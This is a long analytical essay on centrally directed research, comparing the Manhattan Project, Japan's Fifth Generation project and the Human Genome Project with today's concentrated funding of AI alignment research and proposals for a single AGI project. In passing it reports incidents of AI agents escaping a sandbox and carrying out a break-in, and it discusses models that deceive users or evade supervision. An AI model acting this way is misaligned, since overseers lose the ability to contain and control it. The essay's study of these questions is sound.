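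Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to Groves about Abelson's work in late April 1944. Groves had not kept up with it, but he quickly saw its value and gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. Lenfle thinks that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium bomb. They could be combined because every plant made the same product, so one plant's output could go straight into the next.

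This is good evidence for the value of central power, but it raises doubts about central judgement. Only somebody with Groves's authority could have turned three competing methods into one production line in a few months. But the method he added had survived because the Navy, which he did not control, had paid for it. Bush, the head of American wartime science, had encouraged the Navy in January 1943 to support Abelson more generously, so the leaders deserve some credit. Still, if they had taken over the Navy's work in 1942, when they thought it too slow, they might well have shut it down.

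Los Alamos also worked on a second bomb design. The leading design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of weapons engineering, gave implosion a low priority, and the physicist Seth Neddermeyer ran the first tests in what the Department of Energy calls "relative obscurity".

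In autumn 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a fast, even implosion would need less material than a gun. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how this excited Oppenheimer, who put the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky in charge of perfecting the technique. Groves chided Parsons for concentrating on the "safer" gun, according to *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*. Oppenheimer and Groves thus strengthened a minority approach that their subordinate had been neglecting.

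In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, and its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples. A gun-type plutonium bomb would therefore go off too early and fizzle. On 17 July the laboratory's leaders stopped work on that design, although implosion still "looked like a long shot", according to Atomic Archive. Within two weeks Oppenheimer had moved most of the laboratory to implosion. He created one division under Robert Bacher to design the bomb and another under Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. Even then he advised Groves to keep the staff and equipment for the plutonium gun together for a month, in case the measurements were wrong.

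The laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

Independent laboratories probably could not have changed direction so fast, since each would have had its own staff, contracts and hopes for the gun. The leaders were also willing to give up their own ideas. DuPont, the chemical company that was to build the plutonium reactors, favoured cooling them with helium, but in February 1943 its representative Crawford Greenewalt reluctantly chose a rival water-cooled design by Chicago scientists.

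The project is a less useful guide to what directed science usually achieves. It cost about $2.2 billion and had the president's full support during a war, so Groves could usually pursue two promising methods instead of choosing between them. The measurement that ruled out the plutonium gun was also too clear for anyone to dispute for long.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Leaders can also commit themselves before such a measurement exists. In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year programme to develop a "fifth generation" of computers that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge, translate languages and converse with people. Its central institute brought together young researchers from Japan's main electronics companies under one director, Kazuhiro Fuchi.

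Fuchi and his colleagues chose logic programming at the start. In logic programming, a programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. The researchers also decided to design new parallel computers around it, so that the language, machines and applications would fit together. This was a reasonable ambition that only a central plan could have achieved, but it meant that a mistake about logic programming would affect everything else.

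By 1992 the researchers had built working parallel machines and a lot of software, and had trained many computer scientists, but they had not come close to building computers that could converse. Ordinary workstations had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that few customers had reason to buy special machines for logic programming. The ministry, which had spent more than ¥50 billion, offered the software free to anyone.

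The project did hedge against hardware failure by having five manufacturers build different versions of the final machine. If one company's version had failed, another's might have worked. But all five ran the same logic programming language, so, like Nelson's prototypes with a shared flaw, they were all exposed to the risk that customers would not want it.

Spreading the money more widely might not have produced thinking machines either. Other approaches to AI also disappointed their supporters in the 1980s, and computers were far too slow for the neural networks that succeeded later. The project also did not stop Japanese companies from making conventional computers. Because it committed early to one central idea, little of its work was useful after customers turned away from that idea, but this does not mean that anybody had a better one at the time.

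### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, a central plan for reading human DNA, began in October 1990 and was meant to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. NIH and the Department of Energy led it, with partners in Britain and several other countries. It faced a serious rival before it was finished. Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, offers the project as a model for AI and calls the usual comparison of AI with nuclear weapons counterproductive.

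The project's scientists planned to map the chromosomes first and then read the mapped pieces one by one. The alternative, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, was to break up the whole genome at random, read the fragments and reassemble them by computer. In 1995 Craig Venter's institute used this method to read the genome of a bacterium, after reviewers at NIH had declined to fund the work. James Weber and Eugene Myers proposed using it for the human genome in 1997. The project's scientists kept to their plan, partly because human DNA contains so many repeated stretches that a computer might assemble the fragments in the wrong order.

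In May 1998 Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would use the shotgun method to finish sequencing the human genome within three years. That September the public project's leaders moved their deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft deadline up to spring 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. The public project declared its sequence finished in April 2003, more than two years ahead of the original plan and slightly under budget.

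Competition clearly made the leaders hurry. It is harder to say whose method was right, because Celera also used the public project's data, so its draft was not a clean test of the shotgun method. The worry about repeated stretches was partly justified, but geneticists later used shotgun sequencing widely for other large genomes, so the NIH reviewers and the project's planners had underrated the method.

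Central direction gave the public genome project advantages that Celera could not match. The project's leaders got laboratories in several countries to release new sequences within 24 hours, so other scientists could use them years before the whole genome was ready. Celera hoped to sell access to its data, which gave it a strong incentive to withhold them.

Celera could compete because it had private money and a parent company that made the leading sequencing machines. If the public project had controlled the supply of machines, Venter could have argued for his method but not demonstrated it.

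### Centralised communities and hierarchical teams

Three famous projects are too few to show what usually happens, and people remember them because their results were spectacular or embarrassing. Studies of thousands of papers avoid that problem, but they examine smaller kinds of central influence.

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene against a large programme of automated experiments. The experiments had measured the same drugs and genes without regard to published results. A claim counted as replicated if the gene's activity moved in the direction the paper had reported. The study found that 55.6 per cent of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3 per cent expected by chance.

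Danchev and colleagues studied the influence of the community using the 2,493 claims that had more than one paper behind them and consistent results in the automated experiments. They called a community centralised if a few authors appeared on many of the papers about a claim while most appeared on only one. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). For instance, if a claim from the least centralised community had a 67 per cent chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about a 42 per cent chance.

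Danchev and colleagues found that, among claims supported by many papers, those from decentralised communities were about 45 per cent more likely to replicate. A claim with plenty of support from one centralised community was no more likely to replicate than a claim from a single paper. Pairs of papers with shared authors agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for pairs with no authors in common. Researchers who repeat their own work with the same methods are likely to repeat their mistakes.

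The association is strong, but the cause is less certain. Outsiders may avoid claims that already look doubtful, leaving only the original authors to support them. However, Danchev and colleagues also mention that people who have worked together before get more done.

In a second large study, *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (2022), Xu, Wu and Evans used 89,575 statements by authors about who had done what to identify who had led the research and who had supported it. They then estimated the share of leaders on the teams behind more than 16 million papers. Hierarchical teams, which had a small share of leaders, produced less novel work than flat teams and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers attracted more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. Leaders of hierarchical teams published more, and the people below them published less. The same person did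 more disruptive work on a flat team than on a hierarchical team of the same size.

Neither study examined a directed project. The central authors in the drug studies did not necessarily control anyone's budget, and nobody had to obey them. Danchev and colleagues' measure would count the result as decentralised if a director paid ten unconnected teams to check the same claim, and would count a field with no director as centralised if one laboratory kept returning to its own claim. The leader of a project with thousands of staff could fill it with flat teams, so a hierarchical team of six is not a small version of such a project. The studies also measured replication and novelty, which matter a great deal in research but don't show whether a group can get three enrichment plants to work together.

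These studies are therefore better evidence about how a director should organise her teams than about whether to have a director. She should have separate people check important results with separate methods, and expect fewer new ideas from teams where one person does all the leading.

### One goal and several methods

All three projects had a single goal. They differed in how early their leaders chose one method and in whether anyone else could try another. Groves and Oppenheimer paid for several methods while they were uncertain and concentrated their staff once a measurement had ruled out the favourite. The leaders of the genome project had one main method, but a competitor tested the alternative. Fuchi's project had one central idea and no rival approach within the project.

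The Manhattan Project therefore seems to have succeeded much more because a central authority could fund several approaches than because one leader saw which was right. Lenfle reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that managing several approaches takes a strong centre, because somebody has to see all of them and move people between them. Oppenheimer's insight also mattered, since he recognised the value of von Neumann's idea and of Abelson's plant, but he could use them only because work on implosion and thermal diffusion had continued.

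Central direction is most likely to help when the work needs equipment or coordination that separate groups could not provide, and when delay would do enough harm to justify funding several attempts at once. Its leaders need early evidence that they did not produce themselves, and they have to act on it when it contradicts their views. The approaches they fund should rest on different assumptions, or one wrong assumption can make them all fail.

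A leader can want to meet that last requirement and still fail. The five competing manufacturers in the Fifth Generation project were a single bet because they all relied on logic programming, but none of its planners would have described them that way. Seeing the problem required somebody who doubted logic programming, and such a person had little reason to join.

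## Who decides which alignment research gets done

Alignment research has no chief scientist today. A researcher who doubts the leading approaches first has to learn from somebody which problems are worth her time. She then needs a grant or a job at an AI company, capable models to study, and computing power for experiments. Different people control these things, and only the grants are reasonably well documented in public.

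### Grants from outside the companies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest outside funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training for new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

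Individual grants have also grown. Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving, got $160 million, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A new institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety got its first $10 million twelve days after the first conversation. This may help applicants with unusual ideas, since they have to convince only two people. But nobody else has to review the decision, so a blind spot those two share may go unnoticed.

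The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs a smaller fund called the Alignment Project, which gives up to £1 million to each researcher or team. Its first round gave about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Irving's organisation alone got more than four times as much as the whole round.

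The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become much larger than either. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) puts its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. It gave away only $41 million that year, but has since approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months. Little of this may be for alignment. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced more than $130 million in forthcoming grants for a programme that covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models, but did not say how much each would get.

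### How concentrated the grants are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of everyone's squared percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 10,000 when one funder provides all the money and 1,000 when ten funders provide equal shares. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

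The best available list is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information, and they cover all AI safety work, including policy. Two small funders have only one figure each, which is used for both years in the table.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
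| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 72% | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 11% | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 0% | 14% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 5% | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 6% | 2% |
| Six others | 29 | 63 | 5% | 4% |
| **Index** | | | **5,400** | **3,700** |

The grants were therefore as concentrated in 2025 as if just under two funders of equal size had made them all, and in 2026 as if just under three had. Coefficient's share accounts for about 3,100 of the 3,700 points in 2026.

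The exact figure for 2026 depends on uncertain assumptions about funding. A version of the same digest on Manifund, a platform for small grants, lists only $200 million in expected funding from Longview, which would raise the index to about 4,100. If just a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million goes to AI safety, narrowly defined, the original figure rises to about 4,400. Both changes together bring it to about 5,000. Adding the Alignment Project, at roughly $36 million, lowers the original figure only to about 3,600. Every version of the index is at least twice the threshold for high concentration.

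The index also depends on who counts as a separate funder. Longview mostly advises other donors, so its $350 million reflects their wishes as well as its staff's recommendations. Jaan Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and helped start one of the six smaller funders, and Moskovitz also contributed to that smaller funder. Funders that share a donor can still choose different grants, so it seems reasonable to count whoever selects the grants, although more than one budget would shrink if a shared donor withdrew.

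The *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time, and new donors have not yet brought much money. Its compiler had expected otherwise, given the public's growing interest in AI. Most of the growth in funding between 2025 and 2026 consists of larger budgets for people who were already making the decisions.

### Money from Anthropic's share sale

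Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 could change who decides which alignment research gets done. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three possible sources of donations. The company put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees had pledged shares worth roughly another $70 billion, including the company's matching contributions. The seven founders intend to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offer price, but their pledges are not legally binding.

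Hardly any of this money can reach alignment researchers yet. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the founders' shares may be locked up until November 2027. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for payouts. Nobody knows how much the donors will give to alignment rather than global health, animal welfare or other causes.

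Even one per cent of the employees' pledges and matching shares is about $700 million, more than two-thirds of what Coefficient expected to give in 2026. If that sum had arrived in 2026 through many small independent donors, the index would have been about 1,900 instead of 3,700, but it would have been about 5,000 if the employees had given it all to Coefficient to distribute. Busy employees with no experience of grantmaking have good reason to rely on an established adviser, so new donations could leave the same people deciding which research gets funded.

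The new money may also be less independent of the AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although a spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. Stan (2026) notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. This dependence did not stop that investigation, but it means that a crash in AI shares could cut the budgets of the companies and their critics at the same time.

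### Jobs inside the companies

A company can support alignment research by hiring researchers instead of giving them grants. They get a salary, colleagues and usually better models than they could use elsewhere, and the company has the final say over their projects.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they spend on alignment research, because they publish no comparable budgets. It also isn't obvious what such a budget should include, since some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

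Counts of AI safety staff are also disputed over whom they include. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated how many people at leading AI companies work on safety, and suggested that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat, a website that discusses the column, gives the total as 373 people, or 3.4 per cent of the companies' staff, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. It objects that the column does not define a safety role, even though alignment research, policy and content moderation are very different jobs. Readers of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which tried to count the whole field, similarly questioned why one of its lists included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

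Publications are easier to count but may be a poor measure of effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compared the share of safety work in different companies' published research. Its author described the result as an accurate measurement with a doubtful connection to what people want to know. A company that keeps its best safety work secret would score lower than one that publishes many minor safety papers.

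We can still work out how company spending would affect concentration. If outside grants make up a fraction e of all spending, the combined index is

H = e² × H(grants) + (1 − e)² × H(companies).

With $1.8 billion in grants and four companies, the results for different amounts of company spending are:

| Company spending | Index if the four spend equally | Index if one company spends half |
|---|---|---|
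| None | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| $0.6 billion | 2,200 | 2,300 |
| $1.8 billion | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| $5.4 billion | 1,600 | 2,100 |

These amounts are guesses. If each of Olson's 373 people cost $1 million a year, the total would be $373 million, which is less than the smallest amount, but computing power might cost several times as much as the staff. With any of these amounts, counting the companies makes the field look much less concentrated. It also changes who has the most influence. If the four companies spent $5.4 billion in total, divided equally, each would spend more than Coefficient.

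Counting the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI as one body would offset a little of this, raising the index from about 1,600 to 1,700 if each company spent $450 million. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by OpenAI's critics, reports that all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI's board. One of the two exceptions is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

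However, the combined figure can mislead, because a company's budget funds its own employees and an outsider with a rival approach usually can't apply for it. The relevant index for her is still the one for grants, between 3,600 and 5,000, though the lower figures are more accurate for someone choosing between a grant and several job offers.

### Access to models and computing power

Alignment researchers need some things that a grant cannot buy. To study how a model works internally, they need its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To find out whether a training method causes bad behaviour, they may have to repeat the training with and without that method. Companies generally keep the weights and training details of their strongest models private.

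Researchers can pay to study closed models from outside, or they can download and modify open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open-weight models. The credits could pay for many small experiments on an existing model but not for training a frontier model in a new way, so they favour researchers who can test their ideas by adjusting existing models.

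Computing power is less concentrated than access to the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta was probably still below half. A researcher with enough money can therefore rent computing power from somebody else, and Coefficient now encourages the groups it supports to ask for more. But funders can't buy researchers access to a model's weights if its owner won't share them.

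Companies sometimes share more with outsiders they choose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups that will examine its models and safeguards on its premises. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reports that their access looks much narrower than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Even so, such groups gain an advantage over their rivals, because they will know which problems occur in the newest systems and can support their next funding proposals with evidence that other applicants have never seen. This is a form of cumulative advantage, even if the company chose the most competent groups.

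Here too, a researcher whose idea requires a frontier model may be deterred from asking for access to one, and may instead choose a question she can answer with a model she already has.

### Choosing the problems

Funders and companies also influence research by telling people what the problems are. This can help a newcomer a great deal, because much of the difficulty in alignment is turning a general worry into something she can study.

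The Alignment Project asks applicants to address one of two challenges. The project's *Our priority research areas* describes the first as preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and the second as designing systems that do not attempt them. These challenges are broad enough to include most approaches in the field. They would fit less easily with the view that alignment should be a collaboration between people and AI systems, because both start from actions that somebody has to prevent.

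The UK alignment project's choice of advisers may matter as much as its questions. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names three: the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, and Zico Kolter, who is on OpenAI's board. Bengio favours purely predictive AI systems, such as the proposed "Scientist AI", while Goldwasser is known for work on cryptography and proofs. Their backgrounds differ enough that they could disagree about which proposals are promising. The project also received computing power from Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so even a government fund relies partly on the companies.

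Training programmes reach people before they have settled on a subject. OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers lists "agentic oversight" (supervising AI systems that act over many steps) and "high-severity misuse domains" among its priorities, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that Anthropic hires more than 40 per cent of the fellows in a similar programme, and that 78 per cent of the alumni of MATS, which matches newcomers with experienced mentors, work on alignment. These figures show that the programmes bring people into the field, but not whether the newcomers keep working on their mentors' problems, which would be a better measure of the mentors' influence.

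Researchers compare models on standard sets of tests called benchmarks. A benchmark can attract people because a student who improves a score has a clear result to publish, while one who spends a year asking whether the score measures the right thing may have nothing to show. Whoever builds a popular benchmark therefore has some influence over what other researchers work on, even those they have never met or paid.

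Coefficient has recently taken a more active part in choosing problems. One of its grantmakers writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient still saw many critical gaps for which it had received no good applications. It moved staff from reading applications to recruiting people who could fill those gaps, and closed an open call for proposals because it did not have enough staff for both. Recruiting can start work that nobody had thought of proposing, much as a director might assign chemists to a neglected method. But it can fill only the gaps that Coefficient's staff see, and an open call let other people point out the rest.

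### Whether concentrated money has made research narrow

A high index for funders does not necessarily mean that research is narrow. If one funder divided a budget equally among ten approaches, the index would be 10,000 for funders and 1,000 for approaches. If ten funders each gave the same amount to a single shared approach, the two figures would be reversed. Calculating the index for approaches to alignment would mean sorting every grant and company project by approach, and the published totals are not broken down that way.

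According to Longterm Wiki, Coefficient's 2025 open call offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with more available if the applications were good enough. This is evidence that Coefficient was willing to spread its money, but it doesn't show how the money was distributed. If most of the good applications came from three or four areas, most of the money presumably went there too.

Not all the large grants since then have gone to fashionable research. Coefficient funded the mathematicians' institute, although research on mathematical foundations gives few quick results with current models. It also says its teams plan for different possible arrival dates for transformative AI, which should favour different kinds of research. If the field had only small, cautious funders, each might have left such work to somebody else.

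Longterm Wiki's estimate that 68 per cent of Coefficient's AI safety money in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks is the most striking figure on the other side, but it deserves little weight. The wiki gives the year's total as about $50 million, less than a third of Coefficient's own figure of $168 million for a similar set of activities, and the same page lists the number of areas in the 2025 call as eight instead of 21. Even if the percentage is right for the grants it covers, those grants may not be typical of the rest.

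Some researchers think the field is narrow for reasons that have little to do with who pays for it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most people in the field work on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than the hard ones that matter most. He compared them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Existing models are easy to test, and a test can produce a paper within months. Twenty equal funders who all wanted results each year might steer researchers toward the same problems as one large funder would.

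Wentworth's argument has a good answer if today's models already deceive their users or try to escape supervision. Studying those models is then a sensible way to learn about the hard problems, whereas theories that nobody can test may stay wrong for decades. The argument is harder to answer if more capable systems will fail in ways that current models cannot, because many careful experiments could then share the same weakness. The earlier complaint that many alignment methods treat the problem as one of control is also about a shared weakness. Even a list of agendas as long as the *Shallow review* cannot show whether they share an assumption.

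Comparing large and small funders could help separate the two explanations. Manifund lets individuals make grants independently, and in 2025 they made 234 grants with about $6 million. Coefficient made 226 public grants with about $400 million. If the small grants covered a much wider range of approaches, Coefficient's preferences would seem to be constraining the field. If they covered much the same range, the cause would more likely be researchers' training, their tools or a shared belief about what is promising. The comparison would be imperfect because someone with $25,000 can't propose the same experiments as someone with $2 million.

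Coefficient's account of its own decisions supports crowding out better than suppression. It expects to turn down many proposals, "even good ones", because it wants to concentrate on its most important bets. It also says it has gaps that nobody has applied to fill. These statements are compatible if the good proposals it refuses are mostly in popular areas. Nobody may have applied to fill the gaps because too few people have the right skills, or because people assume an unfashionable proposal would be rejected.

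The funders themselves say they want others to share the work. Coefficient has called for a wider range of donors, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. OpenAI said it contributed to the Alignment Project because progress would benefit from a diverse and independent community pursuing complementary approaches. Both statements are easy to make, but Coefficient would have a smaller share of the decisions if new funders joined.

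Some research groups have already reduced their dependence on any one funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. If one of them lost interest in its approach, FAR.AI could probably continue on a smaller budget while it looked for a replacement. It would be more vulnerable if all its funders had taken the same person's advice, because they could all lose interest at once.

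## How a directed AGI project could lock in one approach to alignment

Money for alignment research comes from a few sources, but a researcher turned down by one can still try another. Several proposals would put the most advanced AI work under one organisation. They go into much more detail about which governments would control it than about who would choose its research.

### What the proposals say about scientific leadership

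A Brussels think tank wants Europe to build a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed in 2024 to spend €30–35 billion over three years on about 200,000 advanced chips and 3,000 staff. A Chief Scientist and a team of Programme Directors would lead the research, and the leadership would divide the computing power among three to ten programmes. The Chief Scientist would need to be eminent, because part of the job would be persuading researchers to leave industry.

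*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Executive Director with overriding power, who could appoint and dismiss the other directors, including the Director of Research. A board of politicians from the member countries would appoint the Executive Director and could replace them, but would stay out of day-to-day decisions. At the original CERN, by contrast, each country sends both a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body, according to Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

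Programme Directors would report directly to the leadership and could award grants and choose partners for five to seven years. Before that, each would spend three months refining and defending a plan with the help of independent experts chosen by the Director of Research. An outside board would advise on which programmes to start, but the leadership would decide. A researcher with an unorthodox idea would therefore have considerable freedom once the leadership had approved her programme.

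Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the international satellite organisation. The proposal names no chief scientist. Member countries would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and those companies would presumably provide the scientific leadership. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. A two-thirds majority would be needed to choose the company or to set limits on the model's "constitution", the document describing how it should behave. The other countries would therefore have a say in how the AI should behave, but not necessarily in which research is used to achieve that.

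Forethought, a research organisation, is unsure about centralisation. It tentatively favours an international project, but its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. Its *AGI and World Government* favours making the first project's arrangements explicitly temporary. Under the draft treaty for the Intelsat plan, however, those arrangements could last until five years after AGI, by which time the most important decisions about alignment might already have been made.

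OpenAI's proposals would leave the companies separate. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and, if necessary, slow them down. They did not say who would lead any research. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a later version, a forum that would set standards and assess risks. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their systems become. Its *People must remain in control of the future* still praises commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

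Shared rules can influence research even without a shared project. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. If every company had to meet that standard, they would all have a reason to spend more on making models easier to monitor. That may well be sensible, but it would push them all in the same direction. The head of the AI company Cohere has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

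### The argument for entrenchment

The argument that a directed project could hold on to a mistaken approach has five premises:

1. One leadership would control computing power, hiring and access to the best models.
2. It would favour one alignment paradigm.
3. Approaches without funding would produce no evidence in their own favour.
4. Failures of the favoured approach would be hard to see in time.
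5. Outsiders could not fill the gap.

The conclusion depends on all five. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three.

Forethought's proposal would formally divide control among the founding countries. It would put half the computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and give all the founders access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, using the model's weights would also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These measures would let governments stop the project's work, but would not help anyone start different work. For example, a minister who thought the chief scientist was wrong could not use a data centre to test a purely predictive system.

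Researchers would also have some power, because good ones are scarce. Today an unhappy researcher at one AI company can threaten to join another. If the member countries had banned frontier training outside the project, she could only threaten to give up frontier research. That would be a much bigger sacrifice for her, and the threat would worry the project's leaders much less.

A leader with a large budget could also fund rival approaches, as Groves did when he paid for several ways of enriching uranium. This might even make research more varied than it is now. Juijn and colleagues argue that private companies' approaches are closely correlated because the companies mostly copy each other's strategies. They want their institute to work on neglected ideas instead, such as combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, building systems whose safety can be proved mathematically or that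 reason within human-like bounds, and interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally.

This is the best reply to the whole argument, because if a leader kept funding serious rivals, there would be little risk of lock-in even if the other four premises were true. But she would have to keep funding them under pressure. The 2024 plan would spread its chips over at most five sites, each large enough to train a model on the scale leading companies were then working on. The leadership could have given five programmes a site each or linked all five sites for one much larger training run. A leader who was falling behind industry would find the large run hard to resist. The four neglected ideas also fit the view of alignment as a problem of control, so a leader could fund all of them and still leave that assumption untested.

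An approach without the project's money might still produce some evidence. Researchers can prove theorems and experiment on small models, and the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. According to Juijn and colleagues, by 2024 OpenAI had released a model that seemed to match the original GPT-4, then less than two years old, at less than a hundredth of the price. A university may be able to afford an experiment in a few years that only the project can afford today. That delay would be acceptable if AGI took 15 years but not if it took three. A small experiment also wouldn't settle much if the chief scientist believed that the method would fail in larger models, because disproving that might require the project's own computers.

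Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. A project's leadership could not ignore such a visible failure, but it could respond with a series of individually reasonable repairs to its favoured approach without ever learning whether the approach itself was sound.

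Successful tests can also mislead a project's leaders. Suppose they think their approach is 70 per cent likely to work in much more capable systems. An approach that would work passes a given safety test 95 per cent of the time, and one that would fail passes 80 per cent of the time. If the approach passes ten independent tests, the leaders should become 93 per cent confident in it. But if all ten tests have the same blind spot and would always give the same result, they count as one test, and the leaders' confidence should rise to just 73 per cent. Supporters of the approach who designed the tests may not know whether the tests share a blind spot.

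Researchers outside the project would still have some room to work. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, roughly a hundred times as many as GPT-4 took, although the project could change the limit. Forethought also argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that universities and companies carry out some of the programmes, and that the institution release its models openly until they become too dangerous. A single Western project would also probably have a Chinese rival, which might try a different approach to alignment.

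This freedom would be smallest for the most capable systems. They would be among the most sensitive work, which Petropoulos and colleagues would keep in-house with very little outside collaboration. Outsiders could therefore test an approach on less capable models, but not on the ones it was meant for. Forethought adds that with only one project, fewer people would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and companies would no longer compete to look safer than one another. A Chinese success might not help if secrecy kept others from checking it.

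### One leadership or five groups

Suppose a decision-maker has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly dropping the better of two approaches. If one leadership team decides for everyone, the better approach disappears 30 per cent of the time. If five groups decide independently, it disappears only when all five drop it, which happens 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵).

Real groups are not independent, since they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Suppose that all five share one view, right or wrong, half the time and judge independently otherwise. The better approach then disappears about 15 per cent of the time (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.24), nearly always when the groups share a view. If they shared one 90 per cent of the time, the figure would be 27 per cent, and merging the groups would hardly matter. If they shared one only 10 per cent of the time, it would be 3 per cent. So if Juijn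 and colleagues are right that companies mostly copy each other, a merger would destroy less diversity than the number of companies suggests.

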